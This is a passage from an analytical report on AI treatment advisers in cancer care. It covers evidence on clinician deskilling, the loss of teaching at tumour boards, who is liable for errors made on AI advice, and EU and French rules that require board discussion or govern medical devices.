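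The result for the less experienced group is even harder to interpret. Their last phase came about 17 months after their first, and doctors with their level of experience might have improved in that time without any software. If so, a flat result could mean that they missed some of that improvement. Three of the seven doctors also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

Both studies' findings may be correct, because the Polish doctors alternated between days with and without AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect fades after the software is removed. That would do little to help a hospital whose adviser is usually on and occasionally off, because its doctors would be switching between working with and without AI, as the Polish doctors did.

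In Japan, Okumura and colleagues followed endoscopists for three years and found no decline in their performance when they worked without AI. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, reports improvement among doctors who started with detection rates of at least 25% and no change among those who started lower. The study covered a single centre, and some of the researchers had helped develop the software. The editorial contrasts the Japanese result with a decline in Poland "especially among less experienced endoscopists", but the Polish study included only experienced ones.

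Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, point out that doctors in the Japanese data found invasive cancer in 1.8% of procedures without AI and 0.7% of those with it. They suggest that the software may distract doctors with trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the Japanese team answers that there were only 31 and 16 cancers, that these averaged 20.6 mm across and so were large enough for doctors to see without software, and that the two groups of patients probably differed. The reply is convincing about the cancers, but if unmeasured differences between patients could more than double the cancer rate, they could also have hidden a modest loss of skill.

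*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review published in October 2026, relied on the Polish study alone for evidence of lost skill, although the Norwegian trial had already been published. Taken together, the two studies make a short-term drop in effort on days without AI plausible, but they show little sign of a lasting loss of skill.

### From finding polyps to choosing treatment

An endoscopist scans moving images for something small and can miss it if their attention lapses for a second. Choosing a cancer treatment is slower and depends more on knowledge and reasoning, which probably don't fade in three months. If the Polish doctors were simply paying less attention, the equivalent for an oncologist would be checking fewer documents rather than losing knowledge of treatments.

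Research on pilots gives some grounds for concern that clinicians' reasoning could decline too. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), automation leaves pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakens their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose a failure and decide what to do next. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori, however, cite a different study in which automation reduced pilots' manual skills, so aviation is an imperfect precedent for medicine.

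The closest evidence on cancer treatment comes from radiotherapy. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) reports a year-long study of a commercial AI planning system at five sites of a North American hospital group. The system drafts the distribution of radiation dose, which clinicians then review and adjust. The 42 participants included 15 radiation oncologists, 12 physicists and seven dosimetrists (who design the dose plans). Planning became 15% faster and the plans scored better on standard measures. But after a few months, one specialist said "My intuition is rusting", and another clinician admitted to accepting suggestions without knowing why the AI had made them.

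Ehsan and colleagues conclude that manual skills atrophied. Their evidence came from interviews, workshops and think-aloud sessions with clinicians, so it is better evidence of what participants noticed about themselves than of how far their performance fell. Worry about losing skills may have primed some of them to notice a decline. In a survey of American health workers reported in *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026), 77% of physicians said they worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. But people can lose skill without noticing, so the true effect could be larger than the participants' accounts suggest. The AI system in the study also planned how to deliver radiotherapy, not whether the patient should have it.

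No published study appears to have measured whether tumour board members, or cancer doctors generally, become worse at choosing treatments without AI after getting used to it.

Treatment decisions also differ from colonoscopy in how quickly doctors get feedback. A pathologist can tell an endoscopist within days whether a polyp was an adenoma. An oncologist may wait three years to learn that a cancer has returned, and even then can't know whether another treatment would have prevented it. She therefore learns less from unaided practice than an endoscopist does, and may lose less skill when it stops. Most of the quick feedback she gets on a plan comes from colleagues, many of whom she meets at the tumour board.

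### What a trainee learns at a tumour board

In the prostate case from the OpenTumorBoard collection, a trainee at the tumour board would have learned to ask for the dose of any earlier radiotherapy before proposing another course. An AI adviser that got the case right would have recommended surveillance. The trainee could have read its reasons, but she would not have seen a plausible plan ruled out or learned which colleague to consult in a similar case.

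A trainee who presents a case to a tumour board has to defend a plan in front of people who know things she doesn't. If she suggests operating on a man with a rectal tumour, the radiologist or the specialist nurse may raise something she had not considered. Because she has already committed to an answer, she learns something about her own reasoning from the correction. She also hears senior doctors disagree, which she would not see in a single confident recommendation from an AI adviser.

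When a board discusses fewer cases, trainees get fewer of these lessons. At Barts Health, where triage took an average of 32 patients off the list for each breast cancer board meeting, a trainee who attended 45 meetings a year would hear about 1,400 fewer discussions, although some of those cases would have come back later. The cases that skip the board are supposed to be routine, but beginners need to hear routine cases discussed to learn to recognise them.

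On the other hand, a two-minute discussion in which three people speak teaches very little. If the board used the time it saved to discuss difficult cases, a trainee might learn more from the shorter case list. She would lose the most if the board still met but only approved the software's drafts, because she would attend just as many meetings and hear almost no argument.

### Whether AI can teach instead

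An AI could give a trainee some of what a tumour board gives her, at any hour and without embarrassing her. It could ask for her plan first, question it as a radiologist or an oncologist would, and then invent another case that tests the same point. In *AI in Medical Training and the Risk of Never-Skilling in Clinical Education*, Monnerat distinguishes AI that delivers answers from AI that asks questions and gives feedback. He also notes that direct causal evidence of never-skilling, or failing to develop a skill in the first place, is still lacking for clinical trainees.

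Outside medicine, AI that gives people answers has often improved their work but harmed their learning. Lenharo describes a randomised trial by the AI company Anthropic in which 52 software engineers did a coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI group did particularly badly on questions about finding errors in code, the skill they would need to check an AI's work.

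*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a non-randomised study of 26,811 Chinese secondary school students that estimated higher homework scores but lower closed-book exam scores after they took up AI. The paper also cites an experiment that found AI helped people while they had it but had no effect afterwards, good or bad, much like the Norwegian result.

AI designed for teaching can improve learning. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) cites a randomised trial by Kestin and colleagues in which AI tutoring outperformed active learning in class. But an AI treatment adviser is built to give doctors quick answers, so the trial is weak evidence of what they would learn from using one.

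The evidence on medical trainees is thin. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy improves adenoma detection rates in routine colonoscopy practice*, five trainees found adenomas in 51.5% of 33 colonoscopies with AI and 27.2% of 81 without it. This shows that the software helped them but doesn't show whether they learned from it. *Reply to Henry and East* cites a retrospective study of learning by Orzeszko and colleagues, which reported that trainees who had started with detection software performed better-quality colonoscopies later.

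A teacher can also turn the AI's answer into a lesson. Medical Brief's *AI threat of 'de-skilling' for medical trainees* describes a method called DEFT-AI, from a review in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The letters stand for diagnosis, evidence, feedback, teaching and a recommendation about using AI. A consultant at a tumour board could similarly ask the trainee to find the weakest point in the software's plan, but only if the board still has time to discuss the plan.

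### How many cases it takes to detect a loss

Suppose a hospital wanted to detect a fall as large as the Polish one, from 28.4% to 22.4%, with an 80% chance of success (statistical power) and the usual 5% significance level. The number of cases it would need in each period is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.284 × 0.716 + 0.224 × 0.776) / (0.284 − 0.224)² ≈ 820

The Polish study came close to this only by pooling results from 19 doctors. Each doctor averaged about 42 unaided colonoscopies before AI was introduced and 34 afterwards. With 34 procedures, a detection rate of 22% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way, so the study can't show which doctors got worse.

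An oncologist who plans treatment for 200 new patients a year would need about four years to reach 820 patients, and another four years for the second period. By then the drugs, guidelines and software would have changed. A colorectal board that discusses 30 patients a week would reach 820 in about seven months, but its decisions would reflect the whole group and could hide a decline in any one member's skill.

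The hospital would also need a way to measure skill. A pathologist can confirm an adenoma, but a treatment decision may have several acceptable answers. In the sarcoma ring trial, specialist centres agreed only a third of the time. Survival takes too long to measure and depends on too many other things. Concordance with the AI would be the worst measure, because a doctor who had lost her independent judgement would score very well.

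Testing doctors on old cases would avoid most of these problems. If 21 oncologists each planned treatment for 40 archived patients without AI, the hospital would have 840 decisions in a few weeks, though it would need somewhat more because decisions by the same doctor resemble each other. It could repeat the test a year after introducing the adviser, using cases of matched difficulty and a comparison group of doctors who had not used it. This would remove the doubt, present in the Polish study, about whether a change in patients affected the result. Some cases should contain a decisive fact with a clear consequence, such as previous pelvic radiotherapy, so that graders could agree on who had missed it. Doctors may also try harder in a test than in routine work, in which case the test would miss the kind of lapse in attention that may explain the Polish result.

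### Whether a lost skill would matter

Doctors have given up many skills without regret. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. He says that 15 or 20 years later, surgeons can deal with many of those complications without opening the abdomen.

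Arithmetic supports his argument. Suppose an oncologist chooses the best plan for 80% of patients on her own and 88% with an AI adviser, and after years of using it her unaided rate falls to 75%. If the adviser is unavailable 5% of the time, her patients get the best plan in about 87% of cases (0.95 × 88 + 0.05 × 75). The adviser would have to be unavailable more than 60% of the time before her patients were worse off than if she had never used it.

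Short outages are therefore a weak argument against AI advisers. They matter even less for treatment planning than for colonoscopy, where the patient is already on the table, because most cancer plans can wait a day. A long interruption is more serious, because a hospital that had stopped holding tumour boards could not rebuild one in a week. IBM, for example, withdrew Watson altogether. Lenharo describes accountants who lost access to an automated system after more than a decade of using it and had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Eric Poon, the chief health information officer at Duke Health, said at the meeting where Chehade spoke, "When the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable".

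Unusual cases are a bigger problem because they arise while the software is working normally. For example, AI advisers' recommendations tend to match those of tumour boards less often when a cancer has come back. The oncologist may have to depart from the software's plan for these patients, with less recent practice at making her own. If the adviser takes over the simple cases and she spends the time saved on the hard ones, she could instead become better at them, provided the hospital doesn't fill that time with more patients.

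The arithmetic above also assumes that the 88% is fixed, but part of it comes from the oncologist catching the adviser's mistakes. In the earlier example of 1,000 recommendations, the adviser was wrong in 100 cases, and the oncologist alone would have been right in 60 of them. If she keeps to her own judgement 65% of the time, 39 of those patients get the right plan. If loss of skill cuts the 60 to 45, only 29 do, and ten more patients get a wrong plan. The adviser may still do more good than harm, but the hospital would not notice the ten extra errors, because neither the software nor the oncologist would have flagged anything unusual.

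A doctor who approves an AI's treatment plans gets little practice at making them, and she learned to recognise bad plans by making her own. The comparison with keyhole surgery fails in this respect, because surgeons who gave up open operations still operated every week and saw how their patients did.

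## Who answers for a decision made on AI advice

A doctor who is out of practice at planning treatment still signs the plan. If the plan harms the patient, she may have to explain a recommendation she did not work out herself, and she may be legally liable to pay compensation. At an ordinary tumour board, several other people share these responsibilities.

### Responsibility on an ordinary tumour board

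A tumour board has no legal identity in English law, which assigns responsibility to individuals. Howard, Zhong and Scott conclude in *Are multidisciplinary teams a legal shield or just a clinical comfort blanket?* (2018) that each member can owe a duty of care to a patient they have never met, even if they say nothing in the discussion, but only within their own expertise. For the 74-year-old man with the rectal tumour, the radiologist would answer for the reading of the MRI scan but not for the choice of operation.

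At a 2007 workshop, Australian clinicians, lawyers and ethicists similarly agreed that everyone who contributes to a recommendation shares responsibility for it within their expertise, but observers do not (Evans, Zorbas and colleagues, *Medicolegal implications of a multidisciplinary approach to cancer care*, 2008). Gardner and Wang warn in *Medicolegal issues associated with multidisciplinary teams* that a court could count members who stay silent as supporters of the plan unless the notes record that they dissented or abstained.

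The treating doctor remains responsible for the information she gives the board and for agreeing a plan with the patient. If she departs from the board's recommendation, Howard and colleagues advise her to record her reasons and tell the patient, because his consent may otherwise be invalid. Evans and colleagues expect most claims to arise from wrong information going into the meeting or poor communication afterwards, and fewer from the discussion itself.

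Courts have had little chance to rule on this. In 2008 Evans and colleagues knew of no negligence case anywhere against a team rather than individual clinicians or hospitals. *The costs of avoidable injury from childhood cancer* does mention alleged breaches of duty by British cancer teams, and adds that a board loses some of the protection of a group decision if a core member is absent.

The closest precedents involve doctors who advised colleagues. Gardner and Wang describe a 1980 case in New South Wales in which a surgeon asked a neurosurgeon for a second opinion on a patient with a spinal condition. The neurosurgeon put off seeing her, and she became paraplegic. The court held that he owed her a duty of care although he had never examined her.

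American law is more divided. Pope's *Curbside Consults* explains that in most states, a doctor who gives a colleague informal advice has no treatment relationship with the patient and so is not liable. But in 2019 the Minnesota Supreme Court allowed a claim against a hospital doctor who had advised a nurse practitioner by telephone against admitting a patient, who died of sepsis three days later. The court asked only whether harm from the advice was reasonably foreseeable. That case did not involve a tumour board, but board members who review a patient's scans and record their advice are closer to giving a formal consultation, so they may be liable even in states that require a treatment relationship.

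A board also protects the doctor who uses it. Howard and colleagues point out that a patient would find it harder to discredit the agreed view of ten specialists than the view of one. Gottschling, Zipp and colleagues (2025) write in *Multidisziplinäre Tumorkonferenzen* that a board's recommendation does not bind the treating doctor in Germany, but it can affect how a court judges the care that doctor gave. They regard tumour boards as part of the accepted professional standard, which German law requires both hospitals and doctors to meet.

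Skipping the tumour board is a legal risk, though not automatically a breach. In a 2016 newsletter, the German hospital group GFO Kliniken Südwestfalen advised doctors that failing to present a patient has legal consequences only if the patient can show that it caused harm. The newsletter is a weak source, but its advice fits the general rule that negligence without damage gives no right to compensation.

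### Who could have stopped the error

Everyone who advises at a tumour board owes the patient a duty, but an AI treatment adviser has no such duty and can't be sued. When software replaces the board's discussion, the duties its members would have had either disappear or pass to someone else. The table applies this to the five forms of bypass. Its last column is a prediction from general legal principles, because no court seems to have ruled on any of them.

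| Form of bypass | Who could have caught the error | Who had the authority to act | Who would probably be blamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital stops convening the board | The treating doctor | The doctor for this patient, managers for the policy | The doctor, with the hospital paying as her employer |
| Software decides which patients the board discusses | The treating doctor, or an auditor later | The doctor and whoever runs the triage | The doctor, and perhaps the head of triage |
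| The board approves the AI's plan unread | Any member | The members and the treating doctor | The doctor and the members named in the notes |
| A doctor outside a cancer centre treats on AI advice | That doctor | That doctor | That doctor |
| A patient acts on a chatbot's advice | His doctor, if he mentions it | The patient | The patient, and perhaps the chatbot's developer |

In the first arrangement, the managers who abolish the discussion do not sign the treatment plans. A patient would have to show that the managers' policy was negligent, which is harder than showing that a doctor overlooked something.

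Automated triage could shift some blame to whoever runs it. *Legal medicine implications of a multidisciplinary approach to managing Traumatic Encephalopathy Syndrome* describes an Australian case in which a man with chest pain missed a cardiology appointment and later died of a heart attack. His clinic had a system for following up serious cases, but it failed. The court found the physician in charge of the clinic negligent and cleared the general practitioner who had made the referral. A court might reason the same way if automated triage lost track of a cancer patient. The Australian workshop also advised boards to write down their criteria for choosing cases and their reasons for not discussing any referred patient. A hospital that sorts cases with a language model may struggle to state its criteria or its reasons.

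Approving plans unread is the worst arrangement for board members, because their names are in the notes and their silence looks like agreement, so they could be liable for a discussion that never took place. *Can liability rules keep pace with best practice?*, a commentary on the workshop's advice, urges members to speak up wherever their expertise is relevant and to say when they lack the information to form an opinion. A member who hasn't read the AI's plan can at least say that they lack the information.

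### Many hands, responsibility gaps and liability sinks

Suppose the man's hospital no longer holds tumour board discussions for patients whom its AI adviser classes as routine. A scanned letter in his records mentions the radiotherapy he had for prostate cancer nine years ago, but the software fails to extract this history. The adviser recommends pelvic radiotherapy before surgery and lists no contraindication. An oncologist working alone approves the plan, and the second course of radiation permanently damages his bowel.

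In a 1980 article about government, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described what he called the problem of many hands. He argued that because so many officials contribute to a decision, it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result. The injured man faces the same problem. Engineers built the extraction step, managers ended the discussions, someone scanned the letter as an unsearchable image, and the oncologist approved the plan. Each of them can truthfully say that the harm also depended on what the others did.

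Thompson thought individuals could still be blamed. He proposed asking what each person did and could have known, instead of blaming whoever is at the top or the group as a whole. This works fairly well here. The oncologist could have asked the man whether he had ever had radiotherapy. The managers should have known that a radiation oncologist used to ask this at the board. The engineers could have tested how often their software overlooked scanned letters. Several people are partly responsible, and the difficulty is deciding to what degree.

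In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" that arises when machines learn from data. Their makers and operators can't fully predict how they will behave, and it seems unfair to hold people responsible for what they couldn't foresee or control. The machine can't be responsible either, so nobody is responsible for what it does.

The gap is small in the man's case because overlooking radiotherapy is a known type of error. The models in the Mainz trial made it even when the documents mentioned the treatment, though nobody could have predicted that the software would miss this particular letter. The gap would be larger if an adviser chose a drug because of a pattern in its training data that no one could explain, and the drug then caused an unexpected injury.

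The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worried more that blame would fall on the wrong person than that it would disappear. In what she calls a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure and protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) build on her work in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*, which makes a legal argument about medicine. They fear that clinicians will draw liability away from the developers and managers whose choices contributed to the harm.

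Their account predicts well whom the man would sue, because a claim against the oncologist needs less evidence than one against the developer, and her employer can afford to pay. Whether this is unfair to her depends on how much control she actually had. Lawton and colleagues compare clinicians with Tesla drivers, whose Autopilot gave up control less than a second before impact in many collisions. The oncologist had days in which she could have read the letter or questioned the patient. But the comparison fits better if the hospital gives her five minutes to approve each plan and treats every override as a delay.

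Lawton and colleagues offer an argument but no count of cases, and clinicians who wrongly take the blame for AI errors may be rare. Many people expect it to happen, however. *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'* (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025) reports on simulated consultations about diabetes and childbirth in which British clinicians used a mock AI adviser. The clinicians and the actors who played their patients all agreed that the clinician would be liable, whatever happened.

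### Whom oncologists hold responsible

American oncologists took a different view of who ought to be responsible in the best-known survey on the subject, *Perspectives of Oncologists on the Ethical Implications of Using Artificial Intelligence* (Hantel, Walsh and colleagues, 2024). The survey is now mainly of historical interest. It collected answers from November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, to July 2023. Hantel, Walsh and colleagues posted questionnaires to a random sample of oncologists, and 204 (52.7%) replied.

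Of these, 90.7% said developers should be responsible for medico-legal problems caused by AI. Only 47.1% said physicians should share the responsibility, and 43.1% said hospitals should.

Of the oncologists surveyed, 76.5% agreed that oncologists should protect patients from biased AI, but only 27.9% were confident that they could tell how representative a model's training data were. Even those who were confident may have overestimated their ability, since developers often don't publish enough about their data for anyone to tell.

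Hantel and colleagues also described an approved AI model that chose a different drug regimen from the one the oncologist had planned. The most common response, from 36.8% of respondents, was to present both options and let the patient decide. Only 23.0% thought that patients needed to be able to explain such a model before doctors could use it. Letting the patient decide respects their right to choose, but it can leave the hardest part of the decision to the person least able to make it. The patient's preferences should decide between regimens that are about equally good, but a doctor who offers both when an earlier treatment has made one dangerous has failed to advise the patient.

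Oncologists in academic practice had about three times the odds of switching to the AI's choice (odds ratio 2.99, 95% confidence interval 1.39 to 6.47). They may have known more about such models or just trusted them more.

In *Oncologists' knowledge, attitudes and needs about artificial intelligence in clinical oncology*, Kaddu-Mulindwa, Mao and colleagues (2026) report a survey to which they invited all 42 cancer doctors in Luxembourg early in 2026. Of the 25 who replied, 22 (88%) expected to bear the main legal responsibility for errors made by AI. Kaddu-Mulindwa and colleagues argue that this expectation is a sound reading of European law. Hantel and colleagues asked who should be responsible, while the Luxembourg survey asked who would be, so the results do not show that opinion has reversed since 2023. Doctors can believe that developers should be responsible and still expect to be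 held responsible themselves.

### Negligence and the double risk

To win a negligence claim, a patient must prove that the doctor owed him a duty of care, that she breached it and that the breach caused his injury. Breach is usually the hardest to settle. Howard and colleagues explain that in England a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of doctors would have acted as she did. American juries hear experts from both sides and decide what a reasonable physician would have done. German judges rely mainly on a court-appointed expert.

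All three legal systems compare the doctor with other doctors, not with the software. An oncologist who makes an error by following an AI adviser has to show that a careful colleague might also have followed its advice, because the adviser's being usually right is not a sufficient defence.

In England, a hospital is vicariously liable for its employees' negligence, so it pays even if it did nothing wrong itself. But the patient must prove that an employee was at fault, so the claim still centres on the oncologist. The patient can also sue the hospital for its own negligence, for example in how it trained staff to use the software. Lawton and colleagues think such claims are harder because the patient has to prove more about causation.

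If an oncologist follows wrong advice from an AI adviser, the patient's lawyer will ask why she didn't check it. If she overrides correct advice, the lawyer will ask why she ignored a warning that the hospital had paid for. She faces this second risk only because the adviser leaves a record of its advice.

Her chance of being held liable is

P(liable) = P(harm) × P(liable if harm occurs)

Suppose an oncologist thinks the AI's plan has a 20% chance of seriously harming the patient and her own plan has an 8% chance. If the patient is harmed, a court would find against her in 25% of cases where she followed the AI and 50% where she overrode it. Following the AI then carries a 5% risk of liability (0.20 × 0.25) and overriding it carries a 4% risk (0.08 × 0.50), so the better plan for the patient is also legally safer for her. But if her own plan had a 12% chance of causing serious harm, overriding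 the AI would carry a 6% risk of liability. She would be legally safer following the AI, even though its plan would seriously harm eight more patients in every hundred. These probabilities are invented, and the result depends on whether courts judge overrides more harshly.

### What mock juries decided

Two experiments on a cancer case have tested this. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports the first, in which about 2,000 American adults, recruited in March 2020, judged a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. Each participant read one version of the case. An approved AI system, which the hospital used routinely, recommended either the standard chemotherapy dose of 900 mg every three weeks or a nonstandard dose of 4,500 mg, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants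 rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision, with a higher rating meaning a lower risk of liability.

In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with American adults, German adults and German physicians. The physicians stood in for the experts German courts appoint. The table gives the average ratings.

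| Dose the doctor gave | Dose the AI recommended | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German physicians | German adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard | Nonstandard | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Nonstandard | Nonstandard | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Nonstandard | Standard | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

(The later paper prints one of the physicians' averages as 60.07, an obvious misprint for 6.07.)

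The first two rows show most clearly how overriding the AI affects the way a doctor is judged. In both, the doctor gave the standard dose, as most colleagues would have, and the patient came to harm. In 2020, Americans rated the doctor 1.22 points less reasonable for rejecting an AI recommendation of the nonstandard dose than for following a recommendation of the standard one. In 2023 the gap was only 0.42 points. Tacconelli and colleagues describe their results as a replication, which is true of the general pattern, but the effect was about a third as large. Americans may have become less impressed by AI, or the difference may come from changes in the wording and in the people recruited. Among German physicians the gap was 0.24 points and could be due to chance.

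Both papers treat accepting and rejecting nonstandard advice as equivalent, but they used a wide margin, counting any difference of less than half a standard deviation as equivalence. In the 2020 experiment, participants rated accepting the advice significantly higher than rejecting it (5.09 vs. 4.55), and the result still passed the equivalence test.

Agreeing with the AI adviser never made a doctor look clearly worse, and often helped. If doctors learn this, the law could strengthen automation bias, because agreeing would be both easier and legally safer for them.

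The ratings are also evidence against the fear that clinicians will take all the blame. Only one of the 16 averages fell below the midpoint of the scale, so participants mostly thought the doctor had acted reasonably even though the patient was harmed. The oncologist who gave the man a second course of radiotherapy followed AI advice that looked like standard care, and doctors who followed such advice received some of the highest ratings. But participants might judge her much more severely if they learned that the man's records contained a letter about his earlier radiotherapy.

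A short vignette is a poor substitute for a trial, where jurors normally hear competing experts and discuss the case before they decide. The researchers also excluded many participants for failing comprehension or attention checks, including nearly half of the Americans in the second experiment. Neither experiment included a doctor who worked without AI or one who had skipped a tumour board, so we can't tell whether jurors would blame a doctor for the bypass itself.

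### Product liability

The injured man could sue the developer, but this would be difficult in England. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers liable for defective products without proof of negligence, but Lawton and colleagues explain that software sold without hardware does not seem to count as a product under the Act. Courts also judge whether a product was defective when it was supplied, so the Act may not cover an error that a later update introduced. A producer can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time.

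Even if the Act covered the adviser, the man would have to show that it was defective, and one missed letter may not be enough. If the software overlooks an earlier treatment in 1% of patients and busy doctors overlook it in 3%, the developer can argue that the product is safer than the practice it replaced. The developer will probably also point to instructions telling doctors to check the output.

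The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) extends liability without fault to software, including AI systems. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date. An adviser that a hospital installed in 2025 therefore stays under the old rules unless it is later modified substantially enough to count as a new product. Patients in a country that misses the deadline may have to rely on the old law for longer.

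The directive also helps patients prove their claims. A court can order a developer to disclose evidence. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect or link is likely. This matters for the man, who cannot find out alone why the software missed his letter. The directive does not cover free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a hospital that builds an adviser for its own use from such software may count as the manufacturer and be liable itself.

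Kaddu-Mulindwa and colleagues note that the directive is aimed mainly at producers, so fault-based claims against clinicians remain a matter for national law. The European Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault easier to prove in cases involving AI, but withdrew it in October 2025. European patients may therefore soon find it easier to sue the developer, and will still be able to sue their doctor.

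### Who should pay

Leaving liability with the clinician has some advantages, because she meets the patient, can stop the treatment, and is the person he will ask for an explanation. Some oncologists want this. *AI Is a Copilot, Not a Decision Maker, Oncology Panel Says* (Gallagher, 2026) quotes Johnetta Blakely of Tennessee Oncology as saying that she should be responsible for any order with her name on it.

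*Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* objects that leaving clinicians with all the liability gives developers no reason to improve their software beyond what profit requires. It also argues that whom patients sue matters even when employers pay, because a lawsuit can damage a doctor's career and private life. It adds that professional regulators can weed out bad doctors, while software companies face no comparable mechanism. That is somewhat overstated, because device regulators can act against a product. Lawton and colleagues predict that clinicians who carry all the risk will switch the software off, which could leave patients worse off if their doctor has no tumour board to turn to.

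Making the hospital liable would put the cost on the organisation that chose the software, set the doctor's caseload and saved money on meetings. The hospital can also detect errors across hundreds of patients, which no single oncologist can. Lawton and colleagues suggest that a system-based model of negligence might serve patients and clinicians better than one based on individual fault. They also discuss treating the AI as a member of the clinical team, so that whoever "employs" it answers for its conduct.

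A court judging the AI's advice would have to decide whether to compare the AI with a reasonable clinician or with a reasonable AI. A developer that asked for the second, lower standard would be admitting that its product gives worse advice than a doctor does. The main drawback of holding hospitals liable is that small hospitals without specialists may gain the most from an adviser but are the least able to pay a large claim.

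Most of the oncologists in the 2024 survey preferred to hold developers responsible. Developers know the software best and can correct an error for every hospital at once, but they don't see the patient and can't control whether a doctor reads the output. They are also protecting themselves by contract. Larry Bilbrey of OneOncology told the panel that a recent contract with Anthropic placed no liability on the vendor. Such a term binds only the organisation that signed it, so a patient can still sue the developer if national law allows. But it can prevent a practice that has paid compensation from recovering any of the money from the developer.

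English law lets a clinician who has lost a case seek a contribution to the damages from the developer, but she must prove that the developer was also liable, and the contract may rule out such a claim. Lawton and colleagues describe a proposal by Smith and Fotheringham for clinicians and developers to pay into a joint insurance pool, with premiums based on actuarial estimates of risk. Nobody has measured how often AI advice leads to harm in cancer treatment, so early premiums would be guesses. If everyone paid the same, careful developers would subsidise careless ones.

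No-fault compensation goes further by removing the need to prove negligence, and New Zealand and Sweden already compensate many patients for treatment injuries this way. The man would not have to choose between suing his oncologist and suing a software company, and he would probably receive the money sooner. But with a payment alone, he would not learn why nobody asked about his earlier radiotherapy, and the hospital would have little reason to bring back the discussion in which somebody might have asked. A no-fault scheme would therefore need a separate duty to investigate and explain.

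When a hospital bypasses the tumour board as it did in the man's case, it should probably pay first, because it removed the check most likely to prevent the injury. It could then recover money from the developer if the software performed worse than promised. The oncologist would still have to explain her decision, but she should be personally at fault only if she missed something a careful doctor with the same time and records would have found.

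## What regulation requires of AI treatment advisers

Unlike liability rules, which decide who pays after an injury, regulation applies when a company sells an AI treatment adviser or a hospital starts to use one. As of December 2026, only rules that make tumour board discussion compulsory, as in France, could clearly stop a hospital from bypassing its board. Most other rules control the software or the patient's data and do not prevent one doctor from treating a patient on AI advice.

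### Where the law requires a board discussion

*Article D6124-131* of the French Public Health Code requires doctors to discuss each cancer patient's planned treatment at a tumour board, along with any significant change to it, including a decision to stop treatment. The hospital must file the board's opinion in the patient's record. The general rule has an exception, but the Code always requires a specialist referral board for complex cancer surgery and, under *Article R6123-91-3*, an interregional paediatric board for patients under 18.

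The code also specifies who must attend. If a patient is likely to have surgery, *Article D6124-132-2* requires a surgeon to take part, in person or by video. *Article D6124-133-1* and *Article D6124-134-4* impose the same rule for radiotherapy and chemotherapy. *Réunion de concertation pluridisciplinaire* (2017), a guide from the French health authority (Haute Autorité de Santé), states that at least three doctors of different specialties must be present. The 74-year-old man with the rectal tumour might need any of the three treatments, so his meeting would need a doctor qualified in each.

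An AI adviser can't satisfy these articles, because they require qualified doctors to take part in a discussion. A hospital may still use one to prepare for the meeting. Board discussion is also a condition of a French hospital's authorisation to treat cancer, so a hospital that stopped convening its board would risk losing that authorisation.

The rule is much weaker against a board that meets but approves the AI's plans without reading them. This breaks the duty to discuss, but the attendance list and the filed opinion look normal. OncoNormandie's *Présence des médecins en RCP* (2026) describes how the Normandy cancer network checks that treating doctors attend boards regularly, which the code also requires. Attendance is easy to count, but an auditor would have to sit in on meetings to find out whether anyone discussed the plan.

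Elsewhere, the requirement to hold tumour boards often comes from certification schemes. The German Cancer Society and the American College of Surgeons' Commission on Cancer both make tumour board meetings a condition of certifying a cancer centre, though the American scheme has traditionally required hospitals to discuss only a share of their cases. A hospital that abandoned its board could lose its certificate and perhaps some referrals, but not its right to treat cancer. Under the NHS streamlining guidance in England, people decide whether a case can skip discussion, so software could not decide this alone.

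### When an adviser is a medical device

Under the European Union's Medical Device Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose such as treatment. Software that informs treatment decisions is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery, and class III, the highest, if the decision could cause death or irreversible harm. On a plain reading, an adviser that proposes operations and radiotherapy for cancer belongs in class III.

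Manufacturers can't certify software in any of these classes themselves. A notified body, an independent organisation that governments authorise to assess products, must first examine the evidence that the device is safe and works. This could keep a poor adviser off the market, but the classification rule doesn't require hospitals to use a good one alongside a tumour board. The manufacturer decides which use to seek certification for, and could describe its product as support for boards or, if it had the evidence, for an oncologist working alone.

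The regulation also lets a hospital make devices for its own use without assessment by a notified body. Among other conditions, the hospital must show that no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs. A hospital that built an adviser from a freely available language model might use this exemption, and the adviser would then get less outside scrutiny than a commercial one.

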